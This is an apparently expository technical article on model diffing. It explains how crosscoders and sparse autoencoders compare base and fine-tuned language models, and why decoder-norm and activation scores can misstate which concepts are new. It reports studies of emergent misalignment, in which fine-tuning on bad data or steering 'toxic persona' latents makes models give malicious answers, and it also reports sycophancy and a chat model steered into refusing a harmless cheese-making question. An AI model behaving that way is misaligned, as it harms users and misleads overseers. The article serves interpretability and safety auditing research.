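# Measuring how strongly an interpretability latent is present in a base model and in its fine-tuned version

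## Comparing a base model and its fine-tuned version with a shared dictionary

Model diffing is the study of how further training changes the inside of a language model. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning on conversations produces a chat model, which answers some questions and declines others. Researchers can run the same text through both the base model and its fine-tuned version and compare the numbers each computes internally. In one family of methods, they learn a single dictionary of concepts for both models and look for entries that belong to only one of them.

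In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) learned a shared dictionary for the public base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One entry, number 70149, responds to requests for harmful instructions. Its strength reaches about 76 on the prompt "How to build a bomb?" and stays at zero on a hostile remark about French people, which activates a different entry. The chat model refuses requests for harmful instructions, which raises the question of whether chat training created the concept or the base model already had it.

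Studies of refusal that use no dictionary seem to conflict. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) put 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Some of the base models' refusals may come from ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining text, although LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, still refused about half the requests. They then computed a "refusal direction" for each model by subtracting its average internal state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's direction to the base model produced refusals, and removing it suppressed them. In LLaMA 1 7B, removing it did not suppress refusals.

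In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) transferred a refusal direction from base model to chat model and found that it mostly stopped working. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The same base direction produced 85% refusals in an intermediate version of the model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, a direction for true versus false statements was almost the same in base and chat models.

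These results are compatible, and the two studies share two model pairs. A base model can respond to the direction its chat version relies on, even though the direction computed from the base model has little effect in the chat version. Whether the base model "has" refusal therefore depends on the test, and the answer for refusal does not carry over to truthfulness. A method that works concept by concept needs a more precise definition of a concept inside a model.

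### Model activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, which the next layer takes as input. This vector is the *model activation*, written $\mathbf{h}(x)$, where $x$ is the text up to and including the token. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and its vectors have 2,304 entries. Minder and colleagues used a middle layer, where they expected the richest representations.

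Interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across many entries of $\mathbf{h}$, because single entries seldom correspond to anything a person would name. The refusal direction is one example. They also assume that the model activation extends further along this direction when the concept is more strongly present. They measure a concept's strength by taking the inner product of $\mathbf{h}$ with a unit vector in that direction, and remove the concept by subtracting the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along it.

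A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, models represent more concepts by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works as long as only a few concepts are active on any one token, but it causes interference. If two unit directions have an inner product of 0.1, a concept with strength 10 along one registers as 1 along the other, even when the second direction's concept is absent. The dictionary methods depend on both the linear picture and superposition, which are assumptions.

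A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover the concepts from the mixture without being told what they are. It is a small network that rebuilds each model activation as a sum of a few learned vectors. Each dictionary element, or *latent*, has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$ that determines when it fires and a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ that it adds to the reconstruction when it does:

$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}(x)+b_j\big),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j+\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

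ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the *latent activation* $f_j(x)$ is either zero or positive. The terms $b_j$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|\mathbf{h}(x)-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}(x)\|_2^2+\mu\sum_j f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|_2$$

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second part grows with the total activity of the latents and pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The constant $\mu$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because training could otherwise halve every latent activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

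An SAE does not label its latents, so Minder and colleagues read texts on which a latent fired at different strengths, guessed the common theme, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. A name like "Requests for harmful instructions" is therefore a human summary, and the latent may track something narrower or broader.

### The crosscoder

Training one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model produces two dictionaries with no links between their entries, and two training runs can decompose the same activations differently. The entries can in theory be matched afterwards, but this is awkward in practice. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, proposed building the matching into training. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for several sets of activations at once, from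 different layers or different models, and an SAE is the special case with a single set.

For a base model and a chat model, the encoder takes in the model activations of both on the same text:

$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)+\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)+b_j\big)$$

The result is one latent activation for the pair. Each latent then has two decoder vectors, one for each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds the two model activations separately:

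$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x)=\mathbf{b}^{m}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m},\qquad m\in\{\text{base},\text{chat}\}$$

Here $m$ stands for either model, and $\mathbf{b}^{m}$ is a learned constant vector for that model. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the sums don't capture, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}=\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}$ for the base model and likewise for the chat model. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 and has a base decoder vector of length 0.1 and a chat decoder vector of length 1. It adds a vector of length 1 to the base reconstruction and one of length 10 to the chat reconstruction. The architecture cannot represent a latent as active in one model and inactive in the other, so any difference between the models on that latent has to appear in the decoder vectors. This is why the first users of crosscoders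 compared the lengths of the two vectors.

Crosscoders need some pressure towards sparsity, just as SAEs do, and two versions are in common use. The *L1 crosscoder* of Lindsey and colleagues extends the SAE penalty to both decoder vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}}(x)=\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}(x)\|_2^2+\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}(x)\|_2^2+\mu\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)$$

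The *BatchTopK crosscoder* has no such penalty. It adapts a rule from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, which fixes the number of latents that may fire. For a batch of $n$ inputs and a budget of $k$ latents per input,

$$f_j^{\text{train}}(x_i)=\begin{cases}f_j(x_i)&\text{if } f_j(x_i)\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)\text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest in the batch}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

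Training then minimises the reconstruction errors, plus a small extra term that reactivates unused latents. The limit on active latents applies to the whole batch, so with $k=100$ one token may use 150 latents and another 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that the latents active on one text don't depend on the other texts in its batch. The Gemma crosscoder with latent 70149 is of this type. It has 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the model activation, and about 100 fire on a typical token.

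These equations do not require the second model to be derived from the first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies BatchTopK crosscoders to unrelated models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations matched token by token. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders work poorly when a fine-tuned model differs from its base in one narrow respect, and they add a loss term that favours directions on which the two models differ.

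### Why researchers compare models this way

The idea comes from software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed since the last version. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a team at OpenAI proposed doing the same for neural networks in 2018 to make safety audits easier. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so one would expect it to leave most of the model unchanged. Consistent with this, dictionaries trained on a base model tend to work on its fine-tuned versions. But Minder and colleagues say there is still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities.

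Safety is a second reason to compare the two models. Fine-tuning often introduces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Many theoretical arguments about dangerous AI also concern models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Bad behaviour introduced by fine-tuning can be too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts after being fine-tuned on data containing 5% bad medical advice. A tester who read a thousand of its answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If the training left a trace in the model's activations, a comparison with the base model might find it without waiting for a harmful answer.

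That hope depends on the comparison correctly identifying which concepts are new. If a dictionary lists thousands of old concepts as products of fine-tuning, the auditor will investigate the wrong ones.

### Firing, presence and effect on behaviour

The opening question about latent 70149 conflates three things a researcher can measure separately: whether the latent fires, whether a model contains the concept, and whether the concept affects what the model does.

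The easiest property to check is whether the latent fires, because $f_j(x)$ is either positive or zero. But a crosscoder computes $f_j(x)$ from both models' activations, so we can't tell from a strong response to the bomb prompt alone which model it came from.

A model contains a latent's concept to the extent that its own activation vector, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ or $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}$, contains the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires. We call this quantity *presence*. A concept's presence can be high even when the model behaves as if the concept were absent. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of eight chat models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the frozen classifiers to 138 further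 fine-tuned versions of those models, many of which had become much more willing to comply with harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the classifiers ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The researchers caution that such a result shows what information the model's states carry, without showing that the model uses it.

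The result of the same experiment depends heavily on which token is measured. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened. Measuring only that token would have suggested that fine-tuning was gradually removing the distinction.

Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a concept affects behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the chat decoder vector of latent 70149 to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?". The model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions among its reasons, but then gave some general information about the process. The direction therefore influences refusal in the chat model. They did not test the base model, whose activations could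 already have contained the same vector.

Even a perfect measure of presence would answer only part of the opening question. The base model might already represent harmful requests along the same direction in other texts, with chat training only extending the direction to new ones. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish this from a concept that chat training built from nothing. A measure of presence can test whether the latent is absent from the base model's activations on the tokens where the latent fires, but not whether chat training created it.

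## Observations from decoder norms in the first trained crosscoders

When a crosscoder latent fires, it adds one decoder vector to the base model's reconstruction and another to the fine-tuned model's. If the base model lacks the latent's concept, anything the latent adds to the base reconstruction is an error, so training should shrink the latent's base decoder vector towards zero. The first users of crosscoders applied this reasoning in reverse, looking for latents whose decoder vector was very short in one model and inferring that the model lacked those concepts.

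A short calculation gives the length that training should arrive at. Let $\mathbf{r}(x)$ be what remains of the base model's activation after subtracting the constant vector and the contributions of every latent except $j$. If we leave out the sparsity penalty, the base decoder vector that minimises the squared error over tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{r}(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

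The numerator is a sum of the remainders that gives more weight to tokens where the latent fires strongly. If the remainders on those tokens point in unrelated directions, they cancel and the vector is close to zero. If the latent always fires with strength 10 and every remainder has a component of 3 along the same direction, the vector's component along that direction is 0.3.

### The Δnorm score and its variants

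Minder and colleagues express the comparison as a score between 0 and 1, which they credit to the original crosscoder note. If $\ell_j^{\text{chat}}$ and $\ell_j^{\text{base}}$ are the lengths of latent $j$'s two decoder vectors, the score is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac12+\frac{\ell_j^{\text{chat}}-\ell_j^{\text{base}}}{2\max(\ell_j^{\text{base}},\,\ell_j^{\text{chat}})}$$

A score of 1 means the base decoder vector is zero, 0 means the chat decoder vector is zero, and 0.5 means the two have equal length. When the chat vector is longer and the base vector is a fraction $\rho$ of its length, the score is $1-\rho/2$. Minder and colleagues call a latent *chat-only* if it scores at least 0.9, so its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. A *base-only* latent scores at most 0.1. *Shared* latents score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as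 the longer one. Latents with scores between these bands get no label.

Latent 70149, which responds to requests for harmful instructions, scores 0.936. Its base decoder vector is about 13% as long as its chat decoder vector, so it is classified as chat-only. The highest-scoring latent in the same crosscoder, which responds to users who state something false, scores only 0.953, so its base vector isn't exactly zero either.

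Other researchers instead divide the chat vector's length by the sum of the two lengths. Both scores depend only on the ratio of the lengths and rank latents in the same order, but they can give the same latent different values. A latent with a chat vector of length 1 and a base vector of length 0.5 scores 0.75 on Δnorm and 0.67 as a share of the sum. If latents scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 are classed as shared, this one is shared only under the second score.

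| Base length ÷ chat length | Δnorm (divides by the longer) | Chat share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Cut-offs vary too. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) keeps the Δnorm formula but calls a latent exclusive to one model if it scores above 0.7 or below 0.3, which includes latents whose shorter decoder vector is up to 60% as long as the longer one. *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares language from different historical periods, counts a latent as specific to one period if its longest decoder vector is at least four times as long as the next. It also warns that decoder norms can overstate specificity. Several works apply the score beyond fine-tuning. For example, *Crosscoding Through Time*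 (2025) follows a single model through its pretraining, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) generalises the share of the sum to several models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that standard crosscoders practically never produce a decoder norm of exactly zero. In its comparison of Llama with Qwen, the 500 latents with the highest Llama share had an average share of 0.89, and the 500 with the lowest had an average of 0.17. At those averages, the shorter decoder vector is still about an eighth as long as the other model's in the first group and about a fifth as long in the second. Researchers therefore label latents "exclusive" after training, using a cut-off they choose.

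### Effects of activation size and direction

The score also depends on the overall size of each model's activations. Minder and colleagues found that the activations of Gemma's chat model were larger than those of its base model, which shifted the whole histogram towards the chat side. If all of a chat model's vectors were 10% longer, a concept otherwise identical in both models would score about 0.55. Rescaling each model's activations to the same average length before training removes this overall shift, although individual concepts can still change in strength.

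The score depends only on the lengths of the two decoder vectors, so vectors of equal length score 0.5 even if they point in opposite directions. Researchers therefore check the directions of shared latents separately with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder. When Chaudhari and colleagues compared two models they had trained separately from scratch, a standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two vectors were almost perpendicular. A latent can thus score near 0.5 despite a real difference between the models. For chat-only latents, the opposite error matters most, where the score indicates a difference that isn't real.

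### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

Lindsey and colleagues published the first comparison of this kind in October 2024. They trained an L1 crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the latents fell into three obvious groups, one exclusive to each model and a large shared one. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, so exclusive latents made up about 1% of the total.

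The researchers expected the exclusive latents to show what fine-tuning had added and removed. Some examples fitted this well. Several latents exclusive to the base model, for instance, were for conversations between a human and an assistant that were at odds with how Claude is trained to behave. But the researchers had picked these examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because nobody can check whether a concept is new without knowing what it is.

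Almost all latents in the shared group had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models. A few thousand, however, had vectors with very low or even negative correlation, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these old concepts in new ways. If so, a search for exclusive latents would miss some effects of fine-tuning.

Before the end of the month, an open-source project called *crosscoder model diff replication* repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Its L1 crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens of general text and chat logs. The code rescales each model's activations separately, so the difference in their overall size should not have affected the result. The same three groups appeared, and most shared latents again had closely aligned decoder vectors.

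The exclusive groups differed more in size than they did in Claude. A first count found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues later applied their own cut-offs to the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat-only latents, 98 base-only latents, 14,652 shared latents and 1,369 others. The project's code divides by the sum of the norms, and fewer latents pass a given cut-off when the measure is calculated that way, which may explain part of the gap between the two counts.

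Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for the same two models had 3,176 chat-only latents, twelve times as many as the replication. It also had 4.5 times as many latents in total, and its training text used Gemma's official chat format, which the replication left out. Minder and colleagues think both differences could have contributed. The format could matter because it marks the start and end of each speaker's turn with special tokens, and many chat-only latents fire mainly on those tokens. The number of "new concepts" found in a chat model evidently depends a good deal on the dictionary and the text used.

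### Frequent, mixed and evenly matched latents

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as exclusive if its relative norm was above 0.95 or below 0.05. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several kinds of text with no apparent connection.

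One would expect the opposite if the exclusive latents represented concepts from fine-tuning. A concept such as declining a dangerous request should appear only occasionally, and in recognisable contexts. Polysemantic latents also make the norm score hard to interpret, because the base model may have some of a latent's concepts and lack the others.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the high firing rates of exclusive latents to competition with shared latents for places in a limited dictionary, and they support this explanation with a toy model. To reduce this competition, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts. Each reserved latent used the same decoder vector for both models and received only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as shared latents and became easier to interpret.

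The high firing rates seen in Claude also appeared in Gemma, where Minder and colleagues found them with both L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, with an ordinary "dense" model. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared ones, but latents exclusive to the dense model fired less often.

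The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive latents, which was odd because there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove as many concepts as it adds. The interpretable exclusive latents were also similar in the two models. In a comparison of a base model with an assistant, both sets included latents that fired on examples of chatbot behaviour.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first considered whether they had trained the crosscoder on too many chat transcripts. Leaving the transcripts out reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the numbers exclusive to each model remained just as balanced. Reserving latents for shared concepts did not remove the balance either. Since the Gemma replication had no such balance, they suspected that it came from something particular to their models or training set-up.

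Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also proposed a more specific explanation, which they regard as only a plausible part of the answer. Both models might have a concept of the assistant refusing a request, but the fine-tuned model's version might also fire on the user's prompt. If the two versions fire on partly different text, a crosscoder could store them as two exclusive latents, one for each model. One concept would then seem to have been lost and another gained, when fine-tuning had only changed where a single concept fires. This would explain both the equal numbers and the similar themes.

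### Why the clusters do not prove that concepts are exclusive

The three clusters were persuasive because the crosscoder was trained without labels for which latents belonged to which model. But a histogram of decoder norms describes a trained dictionary, and those norms depend partly on the crosscoder's training loss, which does not affect what either language model contains. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that exclusive latents appear when the L1 penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, but not when it uses the length of the two vectors concatenated.

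Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same Gemma models and layer, and in both about 100 latents were active on a typical token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 and 5. These can't both be accurate counts of the concepts that differ between the models. The decoder-norm histograms alone don't show which is closer to the truth, since an L1 crosscoder might produce spurious exclusive latents and a BatchTopK crosscoder might miss real ones.

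The histogram could also have distinct peaks even if concepts varied smoothly in how strongly the base model represented them, from not at all to as strongly as the chat model. If training set every base decoder vector below a certain length to zero, the affected latents would form a separate peak at 1, and some of them would stand for concepts that the base model represented weakly.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested whether latents exclusive to the same model have decoder vectors that point in similar directions. It ranked 8,192 latents of a standard crosscoder by relative norm and treated the 819 at each end as exclusive. Among the nearest neighbours of the latents at one end, only 16% belonged to the same group, compared with about 10% expected from random mixing. The figure was 98% in a modified crosscoder that fixes in advance which latents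 may contribute to which model. This difference is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the modified crosscoder forces one vector of each exclusive latent to be zero, which helps to separate the groups, and because truly new concepts need not all point in similar directions.

If a concept is absent from the base model, its base decoder vector should be close to zero, but a vector close to zero does not imply that the concept is absent, even if the clusters are perfectly distinct. In the equation at the start of this section, $\mathbf{r}(x)$ is only what the other latents fail to reconstruct. If they already reconstruct the concept in the base model, little of it remains and the base vector ends up near zero, an error called Latent Decoupling. A sparsity penalty can also remove a base vector that would have been useful, an error called Complete Shrinkage.

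These errors could be rare and still account for most exclusive latents, because shared latents are much more numerous. In the Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder, about 990,000 of the 1 million latents were not exclusive to either model. If one shared concept in 200 lost its base decoder vector during training, that would produce about 5,000 false chat-only latents, as many as all the chat-only latents that Lindsey and colleagues observed.

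## Why raw latent activations do not show which model contains a concept

Decoder norms depend partly on the loss used to train the dictionary, but latent activations have limitations too. A crosscoder produces only one latent activation $f_j(x)$ for both models, so a high value does not show which model contains the concept. An ordinary SAE can produce a separate activation for each model, which makes the comparison more informative, but it can still be misread in several ways.

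### One latent activation for two models

If a crosscoder latent fires with strength 10, the chat model may have contributed all 10, or each model may have contributed 5. Researchers could record the two contributions separately, but that would not settle which model contains the concept. Suppose both models contain it with strength 10, and the encoder takes a share $w$ of its reading from the base model and $1-w$ from the chat model:

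$$w\cdot 10+(1-w)\cdot 10=10$$

The result is the same for every $w$. Neither of the common training losses penalises encoder weights, so a crosscoder can detect a shared concept from the chat model's activations alone. The base model would then contribute nothing to the latent's activation, even though it fully contains the concept.

The scale of a latent activation is also arbitrary. Multiplying $f_j$ by a constant $c$ and dividing both decoder vectors by $c$ leaves both reconstructions unchanged:

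$$(c\,f_j)\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_j^{m}}{c}=f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$$

A latent activation of 10 with a decoder vector of length 0.1 contributes as much as an activation of 1 with a decoder vector of length 1. Training favors neither combination, because the L1 penalty and the BatchTopK ranking both use the product of latent activation and decoder length. In Minder and colleagues' examples, latent 70149 reaches about 76 on the bomb question, and latent 20384, which responds to stereotypes, reaches about 48 on the remark about French people. Those activations alone don't show which concept is more strongly present. A single latent's activations can be compared across tokens, since halving its activation halves its contribution.

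### Ranking latents by their rise after fine-tuning

Running one SAE on two models avoids both problems. Each latent activation comes from a single model, and a given latent has the same scale in both. The comparison also takes little compute because researchers can reuse an existing SAE.

The best evidence for this approach comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. This is when fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base model and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad data. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens in 44 test conversations, excluding system messages,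 and ranked the latents by how much the average rose.

They then tested the 1,000 latents with the largest rises by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations. After a first pass at a fixed strength, they tuned the strength for the 40 most effective latents and kept ten. Adding these latents made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent, which had the tenth-largest rise. Its rise perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the behavioural test detected no misalignment.

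The ranking was useful because it narrowed 2.1 million candidates to 1,000 and still included latents with such strong effects. But it did not order the latents by importance. None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona latent made the final ten, and six of the final ten ranked below 200th.

A latent's activation can also rise after fine-tuning when the base model already contains the concept. The SAE had learned the toxic persona latent from the base model, where the latent fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining creates such personas and fine-tuning amplifies them. Ranking latents by their absolute rise cannot distinguish an amplified concept from a new one, because a rise from 0 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 20 to 22.

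Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the ranking on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. From the top 200 latents in each field, they chose about 30 candidates per model, mainly by reading descriptions of what the latents respond to. About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when steered. Steering one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for the fine-tuned models.

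A latent's position in the ranking did not correlate with its effect. On Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Vetter and colleagues also steered 50 random latents from the same top-200 pools. Even at their best steering strengths, these latents produced misaligned answers an average of 0.06% to 0.20% of the time, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. Much of the success therefore came from reading the descriptions. However, all the latents came from the top of the ranking, so the experiment does not show whether lower-ranked latents would have done worse.

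### How a threshold turns a small difference into presence and absence

An SAE latent fires only when its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0, and on some token the model activations' projections onto the latent's direction are 0.90 in the base model and 1.08 in the fine-tuned model. The base model's projection is 83% as large as the fine-tuned model's, but the latent fires only in the fine-tuned model, so the concept appears to be new.

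The size of the error depends on the activation function. A ReLU latent with a bias of −1.0 outputs how far the projection exceeds 1.0. JumpReLU, which many recent SAEs use, outputs the whole projection if it exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. In every row of this table, the true ratio of base to fine-tuned is 0.83.

| Projections (base, fine-tuned) | ReLU outputs | ReLU ratio | JumpReLU outputs | JumpReLU ratio |
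|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.72 | 0, 0 | undefined | 0, 0 | undefined |
| 0.90, 1.08 | 0, 0.08 | 0 | 0, 1.08 | 0 |
| 1.10, 1.32 | 0.10, 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.10, 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 5.00, 6.00 | 4.00, 5.00 | 0.80 | 5.00, 6.00 | 0.83 |

JumpReLU gives the right ratio when both projections exceed the threshold, but averaging over tokens makes the ratio wrong again. If half the tokens resemble the second row and half the third, the average JumpReLU activation is 0.55 in the base model and 1.20 in the fine-tuned model, a ratio of 0.46. The latent also fires twice as often in the fine-tuned model, although the concept is only a fifth stronger on each token.

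An average over all tokens, as in the persona study, combines how often a latent fires with how strongly it fires. A latent that fires with strength 10 on 1% of tokens has the same average as one that fires with strength 1 on 10% of tokens. A higher average may mean that the concept became stronger where it already appeared, that it appeared in new places, or that many weak values crossed the threshold.

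The SAE for GPT-4o used a TopK rule, which keeps the 64 strongest latents on each token. The strength of the 64th-strongest latent is therefore the effective threshold, and it can differ between the two models on the same token. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) points out that a new latent can fire under this kind of rule only if another one stops. A concept can therefore seem to vanish from a model because other concepts became stronger.

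### Other reasons for a latent to cross its threshold

In the example, the projection could rise from 0.90 to 1.08 without any change specific to the concept if fine-tuning made every model activation 20% longer. The longer activations of Gemma 2 2B's chat model could have this effect, because a standard SAE does not adjust for them. Lieberum, Varma and colleagues (2024) trained *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, on model activations divided by a single constant, then built that constant into the finished SAEs' thresholds. These thresholds stay the same when someone runs a base-model SAE on a chat model with longer activations.

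Interference from other concepts can have the same effect. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in both models, and its direction has an inner product of 0.1 with a second concept's direction. If fine-tuning raises the second concept's strength from 5 to 7, the reading of the first concept's latent rises from 0.9 to 1.1, and that latent starts to fire although the strength of its own concept hasn't changed.

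The encoder also fits only the model that supplied its training data. It learns to pick out each concept from the mixtures common in that model, and fine-tuning can change those mixtures or slightly rotate a concept's direction. If a concept of strength 1.08 rotated by 30 degrees, its projection on the old direction would fall to 0.94 and the latent would stop activating. This error makes a concept look weaker in the fine-tuned model, whereas longer activation vectors make it look stronger, so no single correction works for all latents.

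### How well base-model SAEs transfer

If an encoder fitted to one model worked badly on the other, the SAE should reconstruct the second model's activations poorly. Researchers usually test this by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that an SAE trained on Mistral 7B's base model did almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model, although more of its latents fired. Results on Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an SAE trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model increased the prediction loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports successful transfer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language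 model, at every tested layer except the deepest.

However, Kissane and colleagues found that transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights. It also failed on tokens whose activations have extremely large norms, such as the marker that begins a text. Kissane and colleagues had to exclude these tokens, which make up less than 1% of the total, from most of their tests.

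Prediction loss can also miss errors in an SAE's reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues found a larger gap between base and chat SAEs when they measured reconstruction error on the chat model's answers. On users' prompts, inserting the base SAE sometimes even improved the chat model's predictions. They attribute this to chat training, which doesn't reward a model for predicting what users write. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), base and chat SAEs for Gemma had similar losses, but the base SAE's reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original (an angle of about 31 degrees), compared with 0.98 (about 11 degrees) for the chat SAE. An SAE can therefore transfer well on average and still distort a direction that matters for the comparison.

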